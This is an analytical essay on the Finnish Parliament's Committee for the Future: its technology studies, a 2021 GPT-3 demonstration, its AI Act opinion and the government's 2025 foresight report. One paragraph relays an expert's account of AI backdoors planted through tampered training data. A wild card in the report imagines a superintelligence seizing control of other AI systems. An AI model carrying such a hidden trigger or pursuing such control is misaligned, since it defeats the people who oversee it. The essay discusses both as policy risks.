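As the virus spread, the Committee got answers to specific questions within a few weeks and 23 longer expert statements within about two months. It published the statements as *The good and bad consequences of the covid-19 pandemic* (2020). Linturi's study took longer. The Committee asked him what the pandemic's immediate and lasting effects were, which technologies helped most against it, and what policy should follow.

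For *Pandemiateknologiat*, Linturi (2020) reviewed more than 600 public sources, mostly news and articles from the pandemic. He described the pandemic's effects on each of the RTI's 20 areas of need, then rated 18 technologies in every area. A technology scored 1 if its role in solving the problems the pandemic had caused was clear but limited, 3 if it was partly decisive or broad, and 10 if it was decisive. Unlike the general surveys, the study included technologies already in wide use. The table gives some of the averages.

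| Technology | Average over 20 areas |
| --- | --- |
| Data networks and cloud services | 5.6 |
| Vaccine development | 4.5 |
| Digital meetings | 4.3 |
| Digital transactions | 3.4 |
| Protective equipment | 2.9 |
| Disinfection | 2.7 |
| Test methods for the virus | 1.5 |
| Digital entertainment | 1.3 |
| Modelling of the virus | 0.9 |
| Treatments for COVID-19 | 0.8 |

The score for vaccines was a good forecast. The Committee dated its foreword 4 November 2020, five days before BioNTech and Pfizer announced that their vaccine worked. Strangely, treatments finished last, below digital entertainment, although a trial had shown in June that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Linturi gave treatments no more than 3 in any area, including health, while digital entertainment got a 10 in one. As in the RTI's general scoring, lives saved had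 no separate weight.

Linturi wrote that this would surely not be the last crisis, and several of his recommendations would help in a worse pandemic:

- Building rules should limit the spread of airborne viruses through better ventilation.
- Care homes and nurseries should each name a person responsible for pandemic plans, as they do for fire safety.
- The army and other large public bodies should make some of their own supplies with 3D printers, which could switch to other goods in an emergency.
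- Groups used to handling uncertain information should help to describe the situation in a crisis and state clearly what nobody yet knows.

Other recommendations, such as shared parcel lockers, exams taken at home and equal standing for digital signatures, would mostly make life more convenient. The recommendations don't mention laboratory accidents or engineered viruses, though Linturi had warned the Committee about engineered pathogens eight months earlier.

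Linturi focused on new waves of the coronavirus and other crises with similar consequences. He mainly found that people had met most of their needs without face-to-face contact. This worked because power engineers, lorry drivers and nurses still went to work. If a virus killed one in ten of the people it infected, many of these workers might stay at home or be too ill to work, and the data networks at the top of his table would be at risk too. A ranking drawn from COVID-19 may therefore be a poor guide to a much deadlier disease. In a statement to the Committee that May, *Koronaviruspandemian epävarmojen vaikutusten ennakointi* (2020), Linturi had observed that countries which had lived through the earlier SARS epidemic reacted faster. By the same reasoning, no country has the experience to prepare it for a far worse epidemic.

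Linturi recommended making medical data easier to use for tracing infections, and wrote that privacy fears without a serious basis must not outweigh life. He preferred punishing abuses afterwards to restricting data in advance. This may be a reasonable trade-off in a country with independent courts, but it offers little protection if the government itself abuses the data.

The members wrote in the foreword that even digitalisation was not inevitable, and that a long failure of global data networks might have consequences as extensive as the pandemic's but require very different solutions. They had provisionally chosen cybersecurity as one of their priorities. The Committee itself rarely named a possible catastrophe in its work on technology and compared its scale with a known one, as it did here. It did not say how likely such a failure was or what would stop working first.

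### Sustainable development: threats as obstacles to a hopeful plan

*Towards a Better Future* (Linturi 2021), the broadest of these studies, examines how new technology might help or hinder the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which range from ending poverty to protecting the oceans. Linturi turned the 20 regime changes from the 2018 survey into "visions", such as driverless transport as a service or cities that grow their own food. He then rated each vision, rather than individual technologies, against every goal, giving 340 scores. Scores were 1, 3 or 10, as in the pandemic study, with a minus sign for harm.

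Each vision has a paragraph on "key tensions". In its foreword, the Committee defines these as causes and developments that could lead to unsustainable or criminal uses, unintended damage to nature or health, or the accumulation of wealth, opportunities or freedoms "in the hands of the few". This definition of a threat is broad and useful. It doesn't distinguish threats by severity or permanence, so it includes both patent disputes and dictatorships.

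The table contains 294 positive marks for benefits, 15 negative marks for harms and 31 zeros. The positive marks add up to 843 and the negative ones to −25. Linturi gave the top mark of 10 for benefits 33 times and never gave −10. Nine of the 20 visions have at least one negative mark.

| Vision | Goals harmed | Average over all 17 goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work and income: self-sufficiency, sharing and very small businesses | Life on land −3, global partnership −3, gender equality −1, climate −1, oceans −1 | 1.35 |
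| Logistics: deliveries by robot | Peace and justice −3, life on land −1 | 1.41 |
| Automation of work by robots and AI | Health −3, energy −1 | 3.18 |
| Remote impact: telepresence and virtual meeting places | Peace and justice −3 | 2.59 |
| Manufacturing; experiences | Peace and justice −1 each | 2.06; 1.12 |
| Food; energy; built environment | One goal each, −1 | 3.76; 3.88; 1.88 |

By this measure, the most threatening change is self-sufficiency. The members wrote in the foreword that people who no longer depend on jobs, money and public services may care less about common rules, or about nature beyond their own surroundings. This concern is reasonable, but few people would rank it above the dangers Linturi described under logistics, that robots could carry explosives and chemicals for criminals or serve terrorists directly.

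The ratio of 34 to 1 is weak evidence of the balance of good and harm in the world, because Linturi deliberately wrote the visions as futures worth achieving and assumed that societies would largely cooperate. He said he had not explored cases in which people cause a technological catastrophe, such as nuclear war, though "many new technologies enable such dystopian alternatives". He also gave no mark where an effect was unclear or where the good and the bad were equal, so a technology that might either free people or enslave them could look the same as one with no effect.

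### Automation as both opportunity and threat

The automation of work shows how the marks were decided. In this vision, robots and AI services take over many tasks that only people can do now, from translation to health monitoring. They become so cheap that farmers can use robots to pull weeds instead of spraying herbicides. The machines still lack common sense, and the vision does not require general intelligence, so it does not address the loss of human control over AI.

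Linturi gave the vision 10 for ending hunger, for education and for gender equality, where he expected machines to make physical strength less important. He gave it 3 for eight other goals, 1 for four and −1 for energy. He gave it −3 for health because people who lost their work might end up excluded and mentally ill. The total was 54, an average of 3.18, which placed automation fifth among the 20 visions.

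Each mark is based on several more detailed questions, which the English edition leaves unscored. The Finnish edition, from the Committee for the Future (2020), gives their scores in an appendix, where the mark of −10 does appear. Automation scored −10 on mental problems caused by exclusion, and again on whether the savings would come from something other than people's wages or the investment would create work. Linturi combined the answers by judgment, not arithmetic. The first −10 contributed to a mark of −3 for health, and the second to a mark of 3 for economic growth and decent work.

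Under key tensions, Linturi wrote that in the worst case robots would make possible "widespread oppression, despotic administration and automated terrorism". Yet he gave automation +3 for peace and justice, a goal whose questions cover violence and repression. He also thought that robots could prevent violence and exploitation, and evidently expected this to outweigh the danger. If he had given −10 instead, the average would have fallen to 2.41, and automation would still have ranked eighth of 20.

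The study's policy advice is mostly about how to achieve the visions. It includes common standards, public investment, the removal of rules that protect old ways of working and, in some cases, less privacy. In the foreword, the Committee's members wrote that technology alone would not restore ecosystems that were already losing their balance, so it was "absolutely necessary" to make other political decisions and introduce restrictions. Here the Committee did connect lasting damage with a demand for limits, but it named no particular limit, and the damage came more from existing ways of life than from any new technology.

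### Whether asking for threats helped

The three studies describe dangers that the general surveys mostly passed over, including bioterrorism, despotic rule by machine and a long failure of data networks. Their narrower questions made the difference, rather than an explicit search for threats. The genetics study contains the plainest warning about deliberate mass harm, although it had no heading for threats and no scores. Linturi had only one technology to cover, so he had room to consider how somebody might misuse it. In the study of sustainable development, he asked what could spoil a hopeful plan, and the usual answers were high costs, lost jobs and companies with too much power.

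Linturi's test of credibility also excluded the worst cases. In his summary of that study, he classed dystopias with utopias as unrealistic and saw no point in assessing them seriously, because only visions that were "sufficiently credible and likely" deserved it. A nuclear war or an engineered plague is credible but unlikely, and people worry about such events because they would do so much damage. He seems to have recognized this gap, since he called his results preliminary and wrote that the method needed more extensive dystopian descriptions.

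One man wrote all three studies and drew on the same group of volunteers, so the studies can't show what a specialist in biological weapons or nuclear war would have found with the same brief. The members began to look at a wider range of work in November 2020, when they announced a project to review leading foresight reports from around the world and sort the threats and opportunities in them into those correctly identified and those that had not yet happened.

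## Reports, opinions and hearings on artificial intelligence up to 2025

In spring 2021 the Committee for the Future questioned an AI system much as it questions human experts. That autumn it gave its opinion on the European Union's proposed AI Act. In February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it finished a book on AI by 20 specialists. The members and their experts worried mostly about disinformation, badly designed systems and the power of large companies. They rarely discussed AI that might escape human control, and the few researchers who did thought it unlikely or less pressing than other problems.

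### From ethics to security

AI became a regular subject for the Committee in 2018, when neural networks ranked first in its technology survey. The year before, the government had published a national AI programme that aimed to make Finland a leader in applying the technology. Also in 2018, the Committee gave its first opinion on AI, about the European Commission's plans, to the Grand Committee, which settles Parliament's position on EU matters. The members later summarised the opinion in their foreword to the book *Tekoälyratkaisut tänään ja tulevaisuudessa* ("AI solutions today and in the future"; Ailisto, Myllymäki and colleagues, 2022).

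In 2018 the committee's members thought technology was moving faster than the law. They wrote that the best available response was a "culture of experimentation", provided that it came with ethical reflection and a way of turning experience into legislation. They wanted users to be able to find out which facts and values an AI system relied on, and they didn't want public authorities to depend on opaque systems bought from abroad. These safeguards are sensible when a program might wrongly refuse someone a benefit, because that person can appeal and officials can correct the program. Learning by experiment is much less suitable where the first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

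The tone changed in 2021, when the Committee gave an opinion on the government's report on foreign and security policy. Experts described GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that continues a text by predicting the next word. They thought such a system would soon be able to hold millions of social media conversations at once with people who would struggle to tell that they were talking to a machine. The members listed subjects that needed closer analysis, including disinformation, autonomous weapons, the growing power of global companies, and biological threats to people, animals and plants. They also mentioned an increased risk of biological accidents. In the passage they later reprinted, they did not estimate likelihoods or rank the dangers.

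### Questioning GPT-3

The members wanted to see GPT-3 for themselves, so they asked Linturi to arrange a demonstration as part of their expert hearings on the EU's strategic foresight. The Parliament of Finland reported on the session in a news item dated 9 April, *Committee for the Future heard AI probably as the first parliamentary committee* (2021). Linturi's fuller account, dated 11 April, appears with transcripts in the 2022 book.

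GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a neural network adjusts as it learns. Linturi used it through Project December, a service that turned it into a conversation partner. He and Höyssä created two characters by describing them in ordinary English. "Muskie", modelled on Elon Musk, was an entrepreneur who saw technology as the solution to most problems. "Saara", modelled on Greta Thunberg, was an expert in environmental policy. Project December sent GPT-3 the description and the conversation so far, and GPT-3 wrote the character's next line.

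Linturi compared GPT-3 to a playwright. Given a text in which the moon is made of cheese, GPT-3 may continue it as a fairy tale with flying cows.

Before the meeting, Linturi and Höyssä held practice conversations and then put some of the MPs' own questions to both characters.

| Subject of the question | Muskie's answer | Saara's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether technology can stop climate change if politicians do nothing | No single technology is enough, and without political action growth will falter and citizens will react | Cut emissions quickly and stop using coal everywhere |
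| How Finland could benefit from the UN's 2030 Agenda | Develop small GPT-3 devices for teaching | Offer good education and act as a role model |
| What Finland can do about global warming | Develop radical climate technology | Strengthen the Nordic power grid, save energy and eat less meat |
| How to reduce mental health problems affordably | There is no such solution | Safety nets, a basic income and housing |
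| How to raise the birth rate | Immigration would help, but the birth rate itself is an unsolvable problem | Finland has enough people, though combining work and family should be easier |

The meeting took place online. MPs asked questions aloud at first and later by chat. Experts typed the questions on a shared screen, and the members discussed the answers among themselves. Most of the questions concerned poverty, unemployment, education and sustainable development. Muskie recommended more local production and less concentrated power. Saara listed causes of poverty, including unemployment, disability and single parenthood, and proposed creating jobs where people already lived. To test the characters, the members also asked about their weekend plans, and Muskie described plans to dance on the screen against backgrounds of different colours.

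Both characters drew on the same training material, so the members concluded that the answers depended entirely on the values in the characters' descriptions. That is an overstatement, because the training material and the developer's choices also affect what a model writes. The lesson was still useful to legislators, who may not know what instructions a chatbot received before answering them.

Linturi warned that GPT-3's answers could be partly invented and needed checking. One practice conversation with Muskie produced the claim that a kilogram of lettuce had the same nutrients as 3.5 kilograms of meat. Linturi thought such a system was best used to explore a subject before hearing human experts, who often know their own field well but miss its wider significance.

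The session was a demonstration rather than a test. It clearly showed that GPT-3 could stay in character, but advising a parliament takes much more than that. Linturi and Höyssä had reworded the MPs' advance questions and aimed for illustrative answers rather than the best ones. Nobody compared the answers with human experts' answers to the same questions. Some of the opinions also came from the setup. For example, Muskie favoured urban farming under LED lights, an idea Linturi and Höyssä had already included in the character's sample line.

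The chair, Joakim Strand of the Swedish People's Party, called it "one of the most interesting meetings ever". The members decided to continue the experiments and planned to commission a report prepared entirely by AI. *Statement of the Committee TuVL 3/2021 vp* (2021), the opinion they were preparing at the time, was more restrained. According to their later summary, they found that the use of AI in foresight was not yet very advanced. They saw at least five possible uses, including searching for weak signals and sorting observations automatically.

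### Ten billion articles a day

The session led to a project that ran until December 2021. EPTA's *The status and uses of discursive AI* lists deepfakes and AI posing as people among the threats the project covered, and foresight among the possible uses.

Linturi described how those threats might develop. In spring 2021, applications built on GPT-3 were producing nearly five billion words a day, which he compared to 100 million newspaper articles a month. He imagined its successors producing ten billion articles a day in the late 2020s, about 3,000 times the 2021 rate. By then, he wrote, the mass media would be dead, and social media would have come to an end because so many participants were virtual. AI would also make official appeals so easy to write that nobody would have time to read them all. His account of serious damage to public life is concrete, but he didn't estimate how likely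 that damage was or consider whether a country could recover from it.

Later in 2021, Linturi reported that, because of the risks, OpenAI had stopped allowing services like the one the Committee had used, where anyone could freely design a character. He contrasted a future in which companies and regulators decide which values an AI system has, which he named after Big Brother, with one in which each user decides. He acknowledged that users might want to harm themselves or others, but he preferred to trust them, as free societies traditionally do. He also wanted the EU to give every citizen access to a personal AI assistant in their own language, at a fraction of the cost of public broadcasting.

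His argument is strongest against concentrated power, since a single company or government that sets the values of everyone's assistant could influence a whole population. It is weaker on misuse. GPT-3 could do little for a would-be terrorist that a search engine couldn't, but letting users set the limits of a model that can give expert help with a pathogen or a cyberattack exposes many other people to the choices of a few.

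### A book finished just before ChatGPT

After the session, the members wanted a general account of AI for decision-makers and citizens. Nineteen researchers from Finnish universities and VTT, the state-owned research centre, wrote 18 chapters, and Linturi wrote two on the GPT-3 experiment. The first chapters explain what AI is and how it analyses data, perceives, moves, handles language, learns and creates. The next five cover its use in public services, health care, cities, science and the prevention of social exclusion. Six more discuss responsible and safe use, including ethics, data security and automated vehicles. The Committee asked the authors to end with messages for decision-makers and the public.

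Heikki Ailisto of VTT and Petri Myllymäki of the University of Helsinki explained the technology in the opening chapter. In ordinary programming, a person specifies in detail how a program should respond to each situation, whereas in machine learning the programmer builds a framework and the program adjusts itself using examples. A neural network learning to recognise dog breeds receives many pictures labelled by breed and gradually changes its internal numbers until it can name the breed in a new picture. Its answers are never certain, though it may be right 95% of the time.

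Ailisto and Myllymäki were cautious about AI's economic effects, observing that neither the growth predicted by the consultancy Accenture nor the mass unemployment that others feared had arrived. In 2017 Accenture had predicted that AI would double annual growth in Finland and the United States from two to four per cent until 2030. Minna Ruckenstein, a researcher at the University of Helsinki, similarly wrote in a statement for the Committee's international summit in October 2022 that the great promises of such visions of AI had not come true (Ruckenstein 2022).

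The opening chapter's assessment of the limits of machine learning is now outdated. Ailisto and Myllymäki wrote that machine learning could create only very simple programs for narrow, well-defined tasks. They also thought that enlarging neural networks to hundreds or thousands of billions of parameters would not directly lead to more general AI. Their example was a program that can beat the best professionals at the board game Go but can't play any other game, let alone drive a car.

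Yet GPT-3 had just discussed energy, mental health and birth rates with the Committee without separate training in each subject, and had understood some questions in Finnish. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which could also write useful computer programs and interpret pictures. Size was not the only reason for these abilities, since developers had also learned to train models on people's ratings of their answers. Ailisto and Myllymäki could therefore still defend their claim about size alone. But "narrow" no longer described the leading systems well, and readers who had relied on the chapter would have been unprepared for them.

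They were right that larger networks are hard to explain, favour companies with huge amounts of data and computing power, and use a lot of energy. Linturi came closest to predicting what happened next. He wrote that anyone would soon be able to talk to an AI assistant at work and in everyday life, and that people who refused its help would fall behind.

### Why the researchers thought general AI a remote danger

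On the first page of the opening chapter, Ailisto and colleagues listed mass unemployment, a surveillance society and even a fundamental threat to humanity among the threats that people associate with AI. Ailisto and Myllymäki then distinguished narrow AI, which already existed, from general or "strong" AI, which they treated as a long-term goal. Experts disagreed widely about when, if ever, anyone would build the first strong systems. Ailisto and Myllymäki thought it very unlikely that a humanlike AI capable of threatening people could come about by accident. They expected AI to remain narrow far into the future and hoped that online courses would dispel some of the fears people had learned from science fiction.

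They named a possible extreme harm and judged how likely it was, which few authors in the Committee's publications had done. However, they were more confident than their reasons justified. Several companies were trying to build general AI on purpose, and OpenAI had made this its stated mission years earlier. The chance of creating it by accident has little to do with the danger that a system built on purpose might pursue unintended aims.

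Ailisto and Myllymäki also stressed that AI programs have no consciousness or real understanding of the information they process. They pointed out that a program can choose the winning move at go without knowing that it is playing a game. By the same reasoning, a program could pursue a harmful goal very effectively without hating people or understanding what it was doing.

### The opinion on the EU's AI Act

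While the researchers were writing, the Committee considered five government papers on EU digital policy. One concerned the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021. The proposal sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk, from prohibited uses to minimal or no risk. The Committee responded to all five papers in a single 29-page opinion, *Valiokunnan lausunto TuVL 9/2021 vp*, dated 12 November 2021.

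*Tulevaisuusvaliokunnan asiantuntijasuunnitelma* (2021), the Committee for the Future's plan for hearing experts, covers largely the same topics as the chapters of the book. All 19 researchers are listed as having given written statements, because the Committee had asked to use their chapters as evidence. The three people who spoke in person were Linturi, Anita Juho of the government's Technology Advisory Board, and Jussi Mäkinen of the employers' association Technology Industries of Finland. The book and the opinion therefore aren't independent, and where they agree, it may be because they draw on the same people. One expert warned that AI regulation attracted strong economic interests, so Parliament should take particular care in choosing whom to hear.

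The members reported the evidence at length, usually without naming the speaker. One expert mentioned a recent paper by David Silver and colleagues, who proposed that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, could lead to general intelligence. Another, who had studied AI's effects on society, warned of a society full of carelessly designed systems that relied on poor data and that their users didn't understand. People would then live at the mercy of the systems, with nobody in control. The expert considered this a greater threat than rule by machines much cleverer than people. This is the only discussion of machines taking over in the members' account.

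An expert on data security described a more technical way to lose control. A developer or an outside attacker can hide a back door in an AI system by tampering with its training data. The system works normally until it receives a certain signal, and then does what the attacker wants. The expert's example was a program that always approves applications containing a harmless-looking keyword. Finding such a back door in a finished system is practically impossible, so the expert wanted checks on how the system is built. The members' account gives only this example, but the same weakness in software running a power grid could cause a national catastrophe.

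Others warned that global platform suppliers could become powerful political actors alongside states, and that companies, governments and individuals would use AI to influence people in ways that are hard to predict.

The members repeated the warning about carelessly designed systems almost word for word in their conclusions. They added that, if anybody had control, it might be those who govern the algorithms. They left out the comparison with superintelligent machines, so we can't tell whether they agreed with it. They did not say how likely this serious harm was or whether people could regain control after losing it.

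The committee focused more on the dangers of overregulation. There was no agreed definition of AI, and the committee feared that the EU would repeat its experience with genetic engineering, where officials had to apply definitions from the early 1990s to gene editing, which did not exist then. To show how hard it is to classify risk, the experts had described a service that predicts train times. It is harmless if it only informs passengers, but if a driverless car uses the prediction to decide whether to enter a level crossing, a mistake could be fatal. The service's developer may not know that the car is using it.

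The members wanted policy on new technology to start from its opportunities. They regarded Europe's failure to produce technology giants as a serious problem and argued that precautionary rules should not deny people technology that could help the deaf to hear or the blind to see. They asked for an ethical assessment of every EU technology project and for systematic study of possible harms. But they wrote that Europe would lose its lead if it waited until a new technology was completely safe, and that society would benefit more by learning to tolerate mistakes.

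Learning to tolerate mistakes is good advice when a chatbot sometimes gives the wrong opening hours for a library, but bad advice when a mistake cannot be undone. The members were thinking mainly of digital services in their experimental phase, and the proposed Act already treated dangerous uses more strictly. Still, they set no limit on the mistakes society should learn to tolerate.

In their February 2022 foreword, the members summarized their views in 17 points, two of which were listed as threats. The first covered automated cyberattacks, disinformation, and the false impression of intelligence that a humanlike interface can give. The second was the warning about carelessly designed systems. Autonomous weapons, which the members had listed in the security opinion, were not among the 17 points, possibly because the Act excludes military systems.

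### Who handles AI legislation

The Committee for the Future had received the EU papers "for possible measures", so it did not have to respond. It wrote a 29-page opinion, in which it formally concluded that it agreed with the government's position and wished to emphasise its own points. The opinion then went to the Grand Committee. Other committees also examined the proposal from the perspective of their own fields. The Education and Culture Committee, for example, gave its opinion in the Parliament of Finland's *Valiokunnan lausunto SiVL 14/2021 vp* (2021).

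The full Parliament held a topical debate on AI on 17 September 2024. Timo Harakka, a Social Democrat and former minister of transport and communications, thought the debate was overdue, coming nearly two years after the release of ChatGPT. Harakka (2024) told the chamber that AI could transform the economy, society and even the basis of being human, and asked whether and how Parliament should regulate it.

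By May 2025 the EU had adopted the AI Act, but Finland still needed a law to supplement it, mainly to decide which national authorities would supervise AI systems and what penalties they could impose. That month the plenary sent the government's bill to the Commerce Committee. The plenary also asked for opinions from the committees responsible for constitutional law, transport and communications, and education and culture, but not from the Committee for the Future.

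This division of labour was reasonable, because the bill raised questions about market supervision, fines and the powers of officials, which the other committees know more about. The Committee for the Future is supposed to work earlier, while governments are still deciding what they want from a technology. At that stage it can influence the Finnish position in EU negotiations, as it tried to do in 2021, but it has no guaranteed role in turning that position into Finnish law.

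The drawback of an early opinion is that the technology can change before the law is final. The proposal the Committee examined in 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose models like GPT-3. EU legislators added them later. Under the finished Act, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which may include help with making biological weapons and models that people cannot control. The European Commission enforces these rules itself, so they were not a main subject of the Finnish bill either.

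The provisions most relevant to extreme risk therefore came too late for the Committee's opinion, and the bill that went to the Commerce Committee largely didn't cover them. The Committee for the Future chooses its own subjects, so it could address this gap without waiting for a bill. It could ask the Commission's officials how they would recognise a model that was becoming dangerous, and the Finnish authorities what they would do if the Commission told them about one.

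## The government's Report on the Future and the Committee's reply

The Committee for the Future has no guaranteed role in AI legislation, but it leads Parliament's work on the Report on the Future, and the full Parliament votes on the Committee's reply. The government delivered part 1 of the current report in September 2025. The Committee finished its reply on 22 April 2026, and Parliament adopted eight demands on 27 May. Part 1 treats a superintelligent AI that tries to take control of its rivals as a *wild card*, a surprising event that readers can add to the main scenarios to test or disrupt them. The Committee criticised the government for keeping wild cards apart from its main foresight, but Parliament's eight demands do not include ending this separation.

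### From the ministries to Parliament and back

Part 1 is *Tulevaisuusselonteon 1. osa* (2025) by Valtioneuvosto, the Finnish name for the government and its ministries. The ministries prepare the report, the government approves it, and the Prime Minister presents it to Parliament. After an opening debate, Parliament sends it to the Committee for the Future, and other committees may give opinions. The reply then follows the usual process for a Committee report, in which the Committee hears experts and proposes a position, the plenary decides on it, and the government follows up each year.

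In this round Parliament invited 16 other committees to comment by 1 March 2026, and seven did. The Commerce Committee and the Transport and Communications Committee did not comment, although they handle technical safety and network security. Neither did the Social Affairs and Health Committee, which would deal with much of the damage from a pandemic.

The Committee for the Future heard 58 people and received 28 written statements. In autumn 2025 it asked mainly about the quality and usefulness of the government's foresight. It then chose seven themes for closer study in spring 2026, including AI, the Arctic, the changing world order and the long-term effects of the ecological crisis.

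### Earlier demands that changed the report

Parliament had already influenced part 1 through its reply in the previous electoral term. It had demanded that civil servants prepare this part without political guidance, on the basis of evidence and with wide participation, and that they include scenarios of different futures. It had also asked for open discussion of the report with civil society during and after its preparation.

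Parliament had earlier called for scenarios in which international cooperation does not develop as Finland hopes. It added that preparing for such a future did not conflict with working for a better one. Officials may need this reassurance, because a ministry that describes how its own government's policy could fail can seem to be predicting that it will.

The government largely complied with Parliament's instructions. Officials from all 12 ministries prepared part 1 between August 2023 and May 2025, and about 300 people also took part in 40 dialogues about Finland's future. A steering group of state secretaries, who are political appointees, oversaw the work, but the government put its own comments in a separate chapter. Two of the four scenarios are plainly unwelcome. Parliament had specified who should write the report and what it should contain, so readers can check the government's compliance.

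### Fourteen uncertainties and four worlds

The ministries began with an expert survey, which drew 133 answers, and a review of 12 sets of foresight material. From these they identified 26 drivers of change, and in November 2024 they published a nearly 500-page analysis of them. Seven drivers are political, seven social, five economic, three environmental and two legal. Only two are technological: disruptive technologies and activity in space. AI is grouped with all other disruptive technologies in a single driver, while the United States, China and Russia have one each.

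Officials then chose 14 critical uncertainties by asking how uncertain each driver's development was up to 2045 and how much it would affect Finland. They also looked for drivers so strongly linked that a change in one would inevitably change the others. The 14 were the EU, the United States, China, Russia, security, democracy and the rule of law, technology, the global economy, the green transition, planetary boundaries, skills, migration, values, and well-being.

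Each uncertainty had its own expert workshop, and 283 people attended in all. The participants drew two axes and described the four futures formed by combining them. For Russia, the axes were whether its imperial ambitions succeed and whether its political system rests on a person or on institutions. If the ambitions succeed, the result is a "Putin-like Russia" under one person or a "fascist Russia" under institutions. If they fail, the country either democratises or sees its regions drift apart.

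Four outlooks for each of 14 uncertainties make 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, possible combinations. Officials looked for outlooks that could plausibly occur together and built four scenarios from them. The table shows six of the 14 rows.

| Uncertainty | World of Cooperation | World of Tech Giants | World of Blocs | Fracturing World |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security | Safe world | Uncertain security | Security for the few | Existential insecurity |
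| Technology | Techno-optimism | Techno-dynasties | Techno-struggle | Techno-recession |
| Russia | Democratising | Regions drift apart | Putin-like | Fascist |
| Global economy | Fair growth | Multipolar | Old models | In crisis |
| Planetary boundaries | Towards a good life within the limits | Tipping points postponed | Threat of ecological collapse | Ecological dystopia |
| Democracy and rule of law | High-trust democracy | In the hands of large companies | Vetocracy | Controlling authoritarianism |

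The government warns that even in the World of Cooperation, the happiest of these scenarios, Finns may feel so secure that they neglect to prepare for anything else.

Each outlook belongs to exactly one scenario. This makes the four worlds easy to tell apart, but it also ties together outlooks that could occur separately. Existential insecurity occurs only in the world where technology is in recession. In the World of Tech Giants, where a few companies have enormous power, security is at worst uncertain. None of the four scenarios therefore describes a future in which rapidly improving AI threatens people's survival. Officials designed the table so that readers can replace one part without redoing the rest, so readers can assemble this future themselves, but few MPs are likely to do so.

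The second test may also explain why natural disasters were so unlikely to reach the table. It favours influence in both directions, so it tends to leave out shocks from outside the system, however large. A huge volcanic eruption could ruin harvests, raise prices and lead people to move across borders, but none of these effects would influence the volcano.

### Where part 1 puts extreme risk

"Existential insecurity" sounds like the outlook most relevant to extreme risk, but the label doesn't identify a particular catastrophe. In security policy, "existential" often refers to the survival of a state rather than of humanity. The other outlooks in the Fracturing World, which include a fascist Russia, a weak EU and a world economy in crisis, suggest a similar meaning here. Such a world would be terrible for a small country beside Russia, and a national catastrophe could easily happen in it.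 Part 1 gives no probability for any of its outlooks.

The labels of the four technology outlooks are even less informative about danger. They describe worlds where people trust technology, fight over it, let a few owners dominate it or see its progress falter. All four concern what people do with technology, and none suggests a system that acts against the wishes of everyone who built or bought it.

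Part 1 is more concrete about lasting political harm. In the World of Tech Giants, large companies behave like states and respect democratic principles only as far as their interests allow. Power is concentrated among the owners of the digital environment. In the Fracturing World, an elite has crushed civil society and the free media, and it uses AI to restrict people's rights and produce disinformation. Both descriptions identify the harm and who would suffer it, but they don't address whether citizens could regain their power, which would determine whether the loss was temporary or irreversible.

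The most extreme possibilities are among the wild cards. An appendix lists 24, in addition to those in the main text. Five are especially relevant here.

| Wild card | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Technological singularity | A new cluster of supercomputers produces the first superintelligence, which tries to take control of all other promising AI systems. Digital infrastructure everywhere is in danger, and protective measures come too late. |
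| The end of secrecy | China uses quantum computers to break all earlier methods of encryption, and criminals soon do the same. |
| Uncontrolled global warming | The climate passes several critical points, and thawing Siberian tundra releases vast amounts of methane, which speeds up the warming. |
| Global food crisis | World food production collapses, followed by famine, migration and armed conflict. |
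| Preventing the spread of AI | Countries agree on a treaty against the spread of military AI, modelled on the one for nuclear weapons, and set up an agency to monitor it. |

The singularity card refers to what Nick Bostrom calls a "singleton", a single power with nobody above it or able to challenge it. The card clearly states the fear that people could lose control of AI, and its phrase "too late" comes close to calling the harm irreversible. But it is only a few lines long and gives no likelihood, no estimate of how many people might die and no advice. The same appendix has cards about telepathy, the discovery of technology left behind by aliens, and gorillas with enhanced intelligence working as security guards. A reader who doesn't already know the debate about AI can't tell which of these ideas serious researchers worry about.

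The treaty card is also oddly placed. It is the only one of the five that describes a step that might prevent a catastrophe, yet it appears as a possible surprise for Finland rather than something Finland could work for. None of the 24 cards in the appendix concerns an epidemic, an engineered pathogen, a volcanic eruption, a tsunami or a solar storm.

The government acknowledges that its work on wild cards and other disruptive surprises needs attention. In a diagram of what part 1 covers, it promises to develop its ability to deal with them in future.

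Part 1 also lists 30 actions that make sense whichever scenario comes closest to the truth. They are in six groups of five, in no order of importance. Several would help in a catastrophe. The government should protect vital services against cyberattacks, including attacks with quantum computers, and secure the supply of water, food and health care in all circumstances. It should also try to influence international rules on AI and biotechnology, and improve joint foresight on disruptive technologies and their new risks. The list does not name pandemics or AI systems beyond human control, so a ministry could carry out all 30 actions without considering what it would do about either.

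### Praise for the method, and what it left out

The experts whom the Committee for the Future heard called part 1 systematic and of good quality. They said it met the main criteria of strategic foresight: a long time horizon, open treatment of uncertainty and the use of scenarios. They also thought the process had improved greatly since earlier terms. Officials from different ministries had learned to discuss the future using a shared vocabulary, and because they documented their methods, other organisations could reuse the results. Some of the bodies that gave statements were already doing so in their own planning.

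The criticism was more about the foresight's usefulness than its quality. Many experts found it too general. It gives no probabilities for the scenarios, the drivers or the developments within them, and it does not clearly separate likely or unavoidable developments from unlikely ones that would have enormous effects. This makes it hard for ministers to set priorities. Sea-level rise and the arrival of a superintelligence may both deserve preparation, but a government with limited money needs some idea of how likely each is and how bad it would be.

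Experts also wanted the government to connect radical technology and the wild cards more firmly to the rest of its work. They welcomed the cards, but said the government had not explained how a sudden, uncontrollable development would change the scenarios or politicians' choices. Officials could have partly addressed this by adding the card on the end of secrecy to the World of Blocs scenario and describing how banks, hospitals and the army would get through the first week.

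Several experts made a similar complaint about ecological *tipping points*, thresholds beyond which change speeds up and may be impossible to reverse. Part 1 mentions them but does not assess how likely they are, and gives them less prominence than great-power politics. The Agriculture and Forestry Committee, one of the seven that gave opinions, thought antibiotic resistance and diseases that pass from animals to people had received too little attention.

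Some experts thought the civil servants had concentrated on preparedness and risk management at the expense of opportunities, and had been rather vague about futures that Finland might actively pursue. This complaint is compatible with wanting more about danger, because Part 1 covers familiar risks, such as war, debt and an ageing population, at length but has much less about dangers that no ministry regularly deals with.

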